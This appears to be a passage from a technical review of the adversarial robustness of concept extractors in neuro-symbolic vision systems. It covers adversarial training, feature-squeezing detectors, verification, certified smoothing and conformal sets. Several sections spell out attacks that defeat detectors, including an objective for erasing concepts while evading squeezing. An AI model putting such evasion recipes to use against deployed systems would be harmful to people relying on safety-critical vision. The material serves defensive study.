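Nobody can try every δ, so the training loop uses projected gradient descent to search for one that produces a high loss. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For each batch of images, they started from a random point within this limit and took seven steps of size 2 to raise the loss. They then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

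The adjustment treats the altered image as fixed, although an attacker would choose a slightly different one once the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. At the worst image, a small shift in the attacker's choice barely affects the loss, so the gradient at that image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not hold exactly for neural networks, and the attack's seven steps find only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

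Summing the loss over concepts can leave some of them poorly protected. Suppose one change raises the loss for "bicycle" by 2.0, another raises the loss for "red light" by 1.5, and the budget does not allow both. The attacker in the formula picks the first change, so the network does not train on hidden red lights until it is much better at bicycles. Attacking one concept at a time avoids this. The bit predictors of Philippon and Gagné, described earlier, became more robust when each trained on attacks against itself than when all of them trained on the same attacks.

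Rare concepts cause a related problem. *MultiGuard* (2022) cites earlier work on images with several labels, which observed that most images have only a few of the possible labels and that this weakens the training signal from the labels that are present. Having few labels per image can also make test accuracy misleadingly high. Suppose 2 of 20 concepts are present in each image, and under attack the extractor always reports the 18 absent ones correctly but misses each present one half the time. On average it gets 19 of 20 concepts right, or 95%, even though the attack erases half of the concepts that are present.

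### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 got 95.2% of unaltered images right after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. The last column of the table covers only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training.

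| Images and budget | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in this July 2026 survey correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked images, whose changes most people would hardly notice. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on attacked images with a weaker test. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

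More computing power alone would not close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. People score about 90% too, because in roughly one image in ten the attack changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. A permitted change can also remove a single concept, such as a faint bone spur on an X-ray, in which case an extractor that reports no spur is right about the altered picture.

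Finer distinctions are harder to protect. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists results for AWP, an established training method, on the same small type of network. With ten classes, the network was right 81.1% of the time without an attack and 50.1% under attack. With 100 classes, the figures were 54.1% and 25.2%. These numbers do not transfer directly to an extractor, which answers many yes-or-no questions instead of choosing among 100 classes, but concepts such as "reddish-brown belly" and "red belly" also require fine distinctions.

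Adversarial training is slow because each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a weight update takes about eight passes instead of one. Attacking each of 20 concepts separately would take 140 passes before the first update, which makes it attractive to attack one randomly chosen concept in each round. Small networks may not benefit at all. When Mądry and colleagues trained small digit networks against strong attacks, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had taught them the task. This is a problem for a car or a medical device that has room only for a small extractor.

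### Overfitting to the training attack

Replacing the seven steps with the single step of the fast gradient sign method reduces the computation needed for training. Mądry and colleagues found that, when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way learned to handle only the images that this method generates. The networks had no resistance to projected gradient descent and did poorly on unaltered images.

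One cause is label leaking. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the change, so the change can reveal the label, and the network learns to read the label from the change instead of from the object. Label leaking might also explain the NeuroShield networks in the section on traffic signs that recognised more attacked signs than unaltered ones. Labels could leak to an extractor in the same way, because the training attack uses the correct concept labels.

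Newer one-step methods reduce the problem without solving it. *SORA* (2026) tests two of them on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A network trained with an earlier method, N-FGSM, classified 74.9% of unaltered images correctly but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The new method raised accuracy to 84.9% on unaltered images and 35.5% under attack. A hospital that tested the first network only on unaltered images might assume that its adversarial training had worked.

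The protection can also drop sharply when an attack makes larger changes than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it got 89.3% right against their strongest attack of that size. When other researchers tested it with changes of up to 0.4, it got 14.8% right.

Changes distributed differently from those used in training cause similar problems. A limit on each pixel allows faint changes everywhere, whereas a limit on the total change lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels, as with a small sticker. Training on images whose pixels move by only 8 steps does not prepare a network for a pixel that moves by 200. Training likewise gave the bird models of Li, Zhou and colleagues no protection against an unfamiliar perturbation.

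Training on several kinds of change at once can reduce accuracy on unaltered images more than training on one kind. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture. One was trained with a limit on the total change and classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly. The other was trained with that limit, a limit on the change to each pixel, and a limit based on Euclidean distance, and it classified 81.7% correctly. The two training procedures differ in other ways, so the extra kinds of change may not explain the whole gap.

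### Twenty concepts at once

Suppose an extractor reports 20 concepts and gets each one right under attack on 95% of images. If the errors are independent, the share of images with all 20 correct is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

The extractor would need 99.7% accuracy on each concept to get the whole list right on 95% of images. With 112 bird attributes and 95% accuracy on each, only 0.3% of the lists would be completely correct.

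Errors are rarely independent, because concepts share features inside the network. The table shows four ways errors can occur together when every concept has a 5% error rate. The last column matters for systems that use redundancy to correct up to two errors, such as RNPC with a radius of 2.

| Pattern of errors | All 20 correct | At most two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 92% |
| On one image in ten, each concept fails with probability ½ | 90% | 90% |
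| On one image in twenty, all concepts fail together | 95% | 95% |
| On every image, exactly one concept fails | 0% | 100% |

Positive correlation makes a fully correct list more likely, but it also groups the errors. In the second row, an affected image has ten false symbols on average, far more than redundancy can correct. Correcting two errors raises the success rate from 36% to 92% when errors are independent but barely changes it when they are grouped.

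Yang and colleagues propose training with a penalty on how easily an attack on one label transfers to others. The penalty reduces the risk from attacks but somewhat lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It should help most in a system with redundant symbols, where an attack does harm only if it produces several false symbols.

The 36% figure can also apply to an attacker who tries the concepts one by one. If 20 separate attacks each succeed on 5% of images, independently of each other, all of them fail on 36% of images, so an attacker who will accept any false symbol succeeds on the other 64%. But a particular rule may depend on only a few concepts. A rule that uses three of the 20 receives correct values on 0.95³ = 86% of images, if the errors are independent.

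### How feature squeezing works

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed to remove detail that a network does not need but an attacker can exploit. Their simplest squeezer reduces the number of shades. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the new value is

v′ = round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

One bit leaves only black and white. Four bits leave 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

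At first sight, this should remove any change much smaller than 17. Suppose an attacker adds 4 to every pixel. Without the attack, all values from 94 to 110 round to 102. After it, pixels that started between 94 and 106 still round to 102, but those that started at 107, 108, 109 or 110 now round to 119. If pixel values are evenly spread, 13 out of 17 pixels, or about 76%, come out unchanged, and 4 out of 17, or about 24%, move by a full 17. The average shift is

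(4/17) × 17 = 4

which is exactly what the attacker added. The linear detectors in the first section added up small changes over thousands of pixels. Such a detector responds to the average shift, so rounding gives it little protection. An attacker who knows the levels could even leave the other 76% of pixels alone and get the same squeezed image with a less visible change.

The experiments fit this calculation. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method changed CIFAR-10 pixels by about 4 steps, and rounding to 4 bits raised the network's accuracy on these images only from 15% to 21%. Against a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which makes the smallest change it can find, the same rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 84%. Those images probably lay close to the boundary between two classes, where a small disturbance is enough to move them back into the correct class.

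Handwritten digits are a special case because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. With 1-bit rounding, a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that was below 0.2 or above 0.8. The rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on one type of attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by only 0.1 points.

The other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. When the window has an even number of pixels, Xu and colleagues take the larger of the two middle values, so a window with the values 10, 11, 12 and 250 gives 12, which removes the extreme value. But if an attacker adds 4 to all four pixels, the result also rises by 4. Non-local smoothing searches a larger area for similar patches and averages them.

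### Comparing the outputs before and after

Xu and colleagues did not recommend a squeezer as a defence by itself. Their system runs the network on the original and the squeezed image and compares the class probabilities:

score = Σ |p(x) − p(squeezed x)|

The sum runs over the classes, and the score lies between 0 and 2. For example, if the probabilities of three classes change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the score is 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 1.40. With several squeezers, the system uses the highest score. It rejects the image if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise keeps the answer for the original image. The researchers chose the threshold so that the system would reject at most 5% of the unaltered images used to set it.

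They tested the detector on up to eleven attacks, with 100 images for each. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector. The last two columns of the table show the detection rates for the fast gradient sign method and a version that repeats it in small steps.

| Data | Successful attacks detected | False alarms | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 97.9% |
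| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 20.8% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 43.4% | 64.4% |

The high averages for photographs depend on the mix of attacks. Most tests used variants of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which the detector nearly always caught. But it missed almost four out of five successful one-step attacks on CIFAR-10.

Comparing only the final class before and after squeezing is not enough for an extractor, because it would miss the erasure attacks on birds and knees. Checking every concept separately creates more false alarms. If each of 20 checks has a false alarm rate of 5% and they are independent, 64% of unaltered images trigger at least one alarm. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires lowering the rate per concept to about 0.26%, which means setting higher thresholds that let more attacks through.

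The detector in *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) also looks for disagreement, but between two measures of how far an image's features are from those typical of each class. On CIFAR-10, it found 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, it found 94% of attacks, but only 71% of its alarms were correct. Li and Shoukry prove that an attack cannot fool both measures at once if, among other conditions, the typical features of the two classes are far enough apart. Classes of knee images that differ only in a small bone spur may not meet that condition.

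### Attacks that defeated the detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack with full knowledge of the squeezers. They started from the Carlini and Wagner attack and guided the search with gradients from two copies of the network, one run on the image and the other on its smoothed version. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation and afterwards kept only the images that also passed the complete detector.

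The attack succeeded on every image tested, about 100 each from the digits and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 detector combined 3-bit rounding with a median filter. Beating it took changes with a typical (root-mean-square) size of about 2.8 brightness steps, compared with 1 step for a network without a defence. Beating the rounding alone took about 4.3 steps, and beating the median filter alone took no larger a change than beating an undefended network. The attacked photographs had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so the detector rated the attacked images as more normal.

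Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own digit classifier with a stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong digit would do, and on 44% and 24% in two targeted versions. When they limited the change in each pixel to 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% or 0%. They seem to have cut back finished attacks to fit this limit instead of searching for new ones within it, which would understate the danger. They did not repeat the test on photographs, where He and colleagues had needed only small changes.

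Adding randomness to the rounding threshold reduced the figure from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared each image for three different thresholds raised it to 46.5%, but the changes became large and often made the digit unrecognisable.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, defeated the detector using standard attacks that weren't tailored to it. They required the wrong class to win by a larger margin in the network's raw scores. The table gives the results of the Carlini and Wagner attack against the full CIFAR-10 detector, which combines rounding, a median filter and non-local smoothing. The original experiments used a margin of 10.

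| Required margin | Success, any wrong class | Success, least likely class | Typical change for any wrong class, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 78% | 6% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 96% | 94% | 6.5 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 13.0 |

An adversarial image that only just crosses the class boundary often crosses back when the system squeezes it, so the outputs for the original and squeezed images disagree. An image far beyond the boundary stays on the wrong side, so both outputs give the same false answer and the detection score is low. The same should hold for concepts. Pushing a concept score far past its threshold gains the attacker nothing if the system only applies the threshold, but it keeps the false symbol stable if a detector also squeezes the input.

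Combining unrelated detectors did not help much either. He and colleagues combined three that other researchers had proposed, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The size of the change needed to evade detection on CIFAR-10 rose by only 60%, partly because the detectors share weaknesses. Images designed to fool one detector fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

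### Squeezing can remove the finding itself

Median filters and rounding can remove small details that matter along with an attacker's changes. A 3 × 3 median filter removes anything that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels in its window. A bright spot of 2 × 2 pixels covers at most four, and a straight line one pixel wide covers three, so both vanish. Rounding to 4 bits removes faint contrasts. If healthy tissue has a brightness of 100 and a lesion 108, both become 102.

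Even in everyday photographs, some of the detail lost to squeezing mattered for classification. A 2 × 2 median filter reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%, and a 3 × 3 filter reduced it on ImageNet from 69.7% to 62.1%. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports that feature squeezing recovered the original prediction for only 14% of attacked bone fracture images. For one of the attacks, the squeezed images differed from the originals about 23 times as much as the attacked ones did. Squeezing may therefore have erased parts of the fractures, but confirming this would require testing squeezed images that had not been attacked.

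The detector keeps the extractor's output for the original image, so it does not hide a lesion from the extractor. But it can mistake images with the smallest lesions for attacks, because squeezing them changes the output. If 5% of patients have such lesions, a detector with a target false alarm rate of 5% could reject all of their images and still meet the target. A hospital would have to measure false alarms separately for each finding and lesion size.

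### Attacks aimed at the symbols

He and colleagues conclude that researchers should test defences with strong attacks designed to defeat them. For a concept extractor, the attacks also need to target the concepts. AutoAttack tries to change the predicted class, so a defence could score well against it and still be vulnerable to the erasure attacks of Sinha and colleagues.

An erasure attack on an extractor with a squeezing detector could look for the change δ within the budget that maximises

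−Σ over j in E of gⱼ(x + δ) − λ · Σ over all j of |gⱼ(x + δ) − gⱼ(s(x + δ))|

Here E is the set of concepts to erase, gⱼ is the score of concept j, and s is the squeezer. The first sum lowers the chosen scores. The second makes the outputs for the original and squeezed image agree, and λ sets its weight. To insert concepts, the attacker reverses the sign of the first sum. If s involves rounding, the attacker can treat s as the identity function when computing gradients, then check each candidate with the real squeezer.

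The rules determine which concepts belong in E. Under the dashcam rule, an attacker who wants the answer "go" has to erase "red light" and "pedestrian" if both are present. An attack that targets all 20 concepts at once may fail to erase these two, which would make the system look safer than it is. A good test therefore includes separate attacks on single concepts, on sets that would change an important conclusion, and on sets that would change the explanation but not the conclusion.

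The testers must also check that their attack works. A success rate that stays flat as the budget grows, like the 1% for Robust Concept Learning on the knee X-rays, is a warning sign. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, screens models before the main test by comparing white-box and black-box attacks, with a limit of 0.15 on the difference. If an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, the gradients are probably misleading and the white-box result overstates the model's robustness. The tool also tests each model with three kinds of budget, which reveals failures that a per-pixel limit alone would miss.

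The published results should include the share of images with every relevant concept correct, and should report erasure and introduction separately. In the earlier example, where two of the 20 concepts are present, the average accuracy per concept is 95%, but only a quarter of the lists would be completely correct if the errors on those two concepts were independent.

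## Proving how far a perturbed input can move the answer

A defence that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. Formal verification avoids this by calculating limits on how far the answer can move that hold for every input within the perturbation budget, including those no attack would find. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas et al., 2025) applies it to probabilistic systems like DeepProbLog.

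### From pixels to an interval for the answer

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the calculation with an interval. The two-pixel detector from the first section had a score of 14x₁ − 10x₂ − 2.2. With pixel values of 0.6 and 0.4 and a budget of 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. The lowest possible score is 7.0 − 5.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, and the highest is 9.8 − 3.0 − 2.2 = 4.6. The probability of "red light" therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.99 for every allowed image. In a deep network, the method repeats this calculation layer by layer.

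The rules come next. Compiling them produces a circuit that computes the probability of the answer using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Manginas and colleagues attach this circuit to the network's outputs, so that an existing verification tool can treat the two as one large network. Intervals of probabilities pass through the circuit as follows:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

1 − [a, b] = [1 − b, 1 − a]

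[a, b] × [c, d] = [ac, bd]

Suppose a fire alarm sounds if a camera system detects both smoke and heat. Over all allowed changes to the images, the probability of smoke lies in [0.7, 0.9] and that of heat in [0.8, 0.95]. The probability of an alarm then lies in [0.7 × 0.8, 0.9 × 0.95] = [0.56, 0.855], and the probability of no alarm in [0.145, 0.44]. The lowest probability of an alarm, 0.56, is above the highest probability of no alarm, 0.44, so no allowed change can prevent the alarm. If an attacker could lower the smoke probability to 0.6, the lowest probability of an alarm would be 0.48 and the proof would fail. When there are more than two answers, the lowest probability of the right one has to exceed the highest probability of each of the others.

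### Why the bounds can be too loose

The final interval contains every probability an attacker could cause, but it may also contain some that no image can produce. For example, the method bounds smoke and heat separately. If the change that best hides the smoke makes the heat more obvious, no single image gives both 0.7 and 0.8, and the true worst case is above 0.56.

The rules loosen the bounds further when a symbol occurs more than once. For example, a + (1 − a) always equals 1. But if a lies in [0.3, 0.7], then 1 − a also lies in [0.3, 0.7], and adding the two intervals gives [0.6, 1.4], because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of a as if they could take different values at the same time.

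This matters because compiled circuits often split a rule into the case where a symbol holds and the case where it does not. Suppose the probability of an answer is a · b + (1 − a) · c, where b and c both lie in [0.8, 0.9] and a again lies in [0.3, 0.7]. The result is a weighted average of b and c, so it must also lie in [0.8, 0.9]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.48, 1.26], which is too loose to prove that the probability stays above 0.5.

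In principle, the exact range of the circuit's output can be calculated. If all symbols but one are fixed, the output is a linear function of the remaining one, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of that symbol's interval. The overall extremes therefore occur when every symbol is at an end of its interval. With n symbols, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, or about two million for the 21 driving concepts in the backdoor experiment.

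No shortcut is likely to work for every set of rules. The later version of the study, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), proves that a decision version of the core calculation is NP^PP-complete. The "NP" part corresponds to searching for the worst combination of interval ends, and the "PP" part to weighing a possibly enormous number of symbol combinations to find the probability of the answer. Compiling the rules does the weighing once in advance, but the search must be repeated for every new image.

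### Verified sums

Manginas and colleagues tested the method on sums of several handwritten digits. The digit reader had two convolutional and two linear layers and classified 98% of single digits correctly. The table gives the share of sums the method proved correct for every change of up to 0.001 per pixel. The exact version still used intervals for the network, but it used a solver to find the true minimum and maximum of the rules' output.

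| Digits in the sum | Intervals throughout | Exact calculation through the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Looseness in the rules made almost no difference for short sums but lowered the result by 1.6 points for sums of five digits, or about 33 of the 2,000 test sums. The exact version was far slower. With five digits and a perturbation budget of 0.01, it did not finish any sum within 72 hours, even though its solver could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, a tool that verifies networks exactly, took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit reader alone.

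The budget of 0.001 in the table is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The attacks on colour photographs in the previous section typically used a budget of 8 steps, about 30 times as large.

### Verified driving rules

The second test used dashcam videos. Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 frames and trained two networks with six layers each on images of 240 × 320 pixels. One network detects red lights and cars in front, with an accuracy of 97.2%, and the other chooses whether to brake or accelerate, with an accuracy of 96.3%. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the outputs obey the rules is

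P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, P is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. An image counts as verified if P stays above 0.5 for every allowed change.

| Budget | In brightness steps | Verified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
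| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% |

The 0% means that the intervals had grown too wide to prove anything, not that an attack exists for every image. Most of the widening came from the networks, since exact calculation through the small set of rules gave nearly identical results. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter methods and training designed to make verification easier to make larger budgets feasible. Speed is already less of an obstacle, as each image took about 0.09 seconds at every budget.

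Even a successful proof shows only that the two networks' outputs remain compatible with each other, and they can both be wrong. Suppose an attack hides a red light from both networks. The detector gives the red light a probability of 0.1, and the other network gives accelerating a probability of 0.9. With no car in front, P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, so the check passes even though the car drives through the red light.

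### Certified votes

Rule voting, as in the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline, can also come with a guarantee. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies randomised smoothing, the noise-based method that gave the guarantees for concept models on generated images, to the detectors and rules as a whole. Smoothing works for any function, so the guarantee holds even though CARE approximates its weighted rules with a neural network because calculating them exactly would be too slow.

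The animal version has 50 species, 85 attributes and 28 broader groups such as "big cat", linked by 1,590 rules. The researchers tested it on 500 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows the share of inputs for which the answer was correct and no allowed change could alter it. For the animals, the confidence level is 99.9%.

| Task | Allowed change | Best earlier method | CARE |
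|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Euclidean length 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Five-letter words | Euclidean length 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German traffic signs | Euclidean length 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The large gain on words probably comes from redundancy. Only 50 of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter strings are valid, so a single misread letter rarely produces another valid word. On the animals, a single network trained on the same extra labels but without rules reached only 34.0%, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. However, part of the gain may come from CARE's separate networks for the attributes.

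A perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 2.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, a change of length √3, or about 1.7. Changing two pixels this way exceeds the limit. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value can move by only about 1.3 brightness steps.

The certified system mentioned in the section on traffic signs divides the proof into two parts. In an early version of that study, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, first use smoothing to bound each detector's probability. With a smoothed probability g, noise of size σ and an allowed change of length C, the new probability lies between

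Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ)

Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If g is 0.9 and C equals σ, the interval is [0.61, 0.99]. A second calculation then bounds how far the answer computed by the rules can move when every probability stays within its interval.

On images of primates, certified robustness exceeded 50% when an attacker added a perturbation of length up to 0.5 to the input of half of the detectors. That condition applies to an attacker who can reach only some sensors, but if all the detectors receive the same image, altering it affects all of them. On stock market news, certified robustness was almost 100% with every detector attacked. In that test, the researchers directly limited the change in the detectors' confidence to 0.5, so the result does not show which changes to the text would stay within that limit.

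### Passing on a set of possible symbols

An extractor can also represent uncertainty by giving the engine several possible symbols. If it outputs both "red" and "not red" for the light, the dashcam rule yields both "stop" and "go", and a car programmed to be cautious stops. The set must be large enough to contain the correct symbol most of the time but small enough to be useful.

Conformal prediction chooses the size of the set using labelled examples held out of training. Suppose a hospital has 99 such examples and wants the true symbol in the set at least 90% of the time. It records the probability the extractor gave the true symbol in each example, sorts these values from high to low and takes the 90th. If that value is 0.2, the set for a new image contains every symbol with a probability of at least 0.2. A digit with probabilities of 0.55 for 4, 0.30 for 9 and 0.10 for 7 gives the set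 {4, 9}.

Separate sets for the symbols and the answer can contradict each other. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents COCOCO, a method that removes these contradictions. It keeps only symbol combinations that lead to an answer in the answer set, and only answers that some combination in the symbol set leads to. If two digits may be (4, 3) or (9, 3) and their sum may be 7 or 8, only (4, 3) and 7 remain. One pass is enough, because every remaining combination leads to a remaining answer.

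The method excludes the truth if either original set omitted it. If the symbol set omits the true combination and the answer set omits the true answer at most 10% of the time each, then each final set contains the truth at least 80% of the time, provided the rules connect the true symbols to the true answer.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared COCOCO with a simpler method that uses the rules to shrink only the answer set. The table gives results for DeepProbLog, with the simpler method's result first in each pair.

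| Data | Single prediction correct for all concepts | Average number of combinations in the set | Set contains the true combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47% | 5.30 / 2.90 | 91% / 83% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.06 / 53.49 | 90% / 83% |
| Photographs of ten classes | 43% | 6.33 / 5.85 | 92% / 84% |
| Digit pairs with reasoning shortcuts | 13% | 100 / 12.13 | 100% / 90% |

For the digit pairs, the extractor had learned wrong meanings, and the simpler method returned all 100 possible pairs, a set that must contain the correct pair but excludes nothing. The rules reduced it to about 12. For the X-rays, COCOCO halved the list a doctor would have to consider but omitted the true combination in 17% of cases instead of 9%.

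The rules are incomplete for the photographs because dogs and horses have identical concepts in that dataset, as do cars and trucks. The rules therefore recover the right class from the true concepts only 80% of the time, which lowers the guarantee for the class to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, although the measured figure was 0.89.

### Why an attacker can break the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image could just as well have been one of the labelled examples. An attacker's image violates this assumption because the attacker chose it to make the extractor fail. In the digit example, lowering the probability of the true 4 from 0.55 to 0.15 removes the 4 from the set. If the attacker can do this to every image, the set never contains the correct label, however carefully the hospital chose the threshold. Adding attacked images to the labelled examples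 helps only if later attacks resemble them.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem on traffic signs, small colour photographs and animals. Under projected gradient descent with a Euclidean length of 0.25, the ordinary sets contained the right class less often than the promised 90%. COLEP restores the guarantee for changes up to a chosen length by using the worst-case probability of each labelled example's true class to set the threshold. If that class has a probability of 0.7 but an allowed change could lower it to 0.5, COLEP records 0.5. This makes the threshold more lenient, so the sets tend to grow. In the tests, COLEP's sets contained the right class more than 90% of the time, even when the attack targeted the detectors and rules together.

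COLEP's rules also correct the class probabilities, but a single rule may not correct them enough. In the researchers' example, the main classifier gives a speed limit sign a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign, and the shape detector finds no octagon. For a rule of weight w, the corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · eʷ)

With the weight of 1.5 that Kang and colleagues used in their experiments, this is 0.67, so "stop sign" is still the more likely answer. The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to reverse that. COLEP's sets also contain only final classes, so its guarantee does not cover the concept lists that COCOCO returns.

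### Interfaces that carry uncertainty

Intervals and sets are useful only if the symbolic engine can accept them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the interface between a network and a symbolic engine should specify more than a list of facts. A report of a pedestrian, for example, would include the evidence, its estimated uncertainty, when and where the report holds, and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. When those conditions fail, the detector should report "unknown".

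An explicit "unknown" would prevent the error described earlier in which an engine infers an empty road from a missing pedestrian symbol. It would not help against an attack that makes the detector report with high confidence that no pedestrian is there.

Zheng and colleagues suggest writing the specification as a contract that lists assumptions and the requirements the detector must meet when they hold. For example, if it is daylight and pixels change by at most 0.0001, the probability of "red light" must stay within a stated interval. They emphasise that the contract is not a guarantee by itself, so someone still has to test or prove that the detector meets it.

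The assumption about pixel changes is hard to check in use because the car receives the altered image without the original. But the car can check whether the answer is the same for every image within the budget of the one it received. If it is, and the attacker stayed within that budget, the original must have had the same answer. At 0.09 seconds per image, the car could run about 11 such checks per second with the networks and hardware of Manginas and colleagues.

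### What no certificate covers

A certificate covers only perturbations within its budget. Stickers on a stop sign change a few pixels by a large amount, and a forged sentence in a hospital letter changes the text rather than slightly altering pixel values. The proofs for driving images would not apply to either attack, even at budgets where nearly every image passed verification.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is true, so it cannot rule out poisoned training. A network with a backdoor can pass verification on all its test images because adding the white square that triggers the backdoor changes an image by far more than the budget allows. If the trigger reliably makes the network output a 1, small changes to the triggered image will probably not alter that output, and the method could then certify the false answer.

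Verification also does not check whether the rules are adequate. If a driving program stops for pedestrians and red lights but has no rule for cyclists, the extractor can identify a cyclist correctly under every allowed change to the input, and verification can then prove that the car will always drive on.
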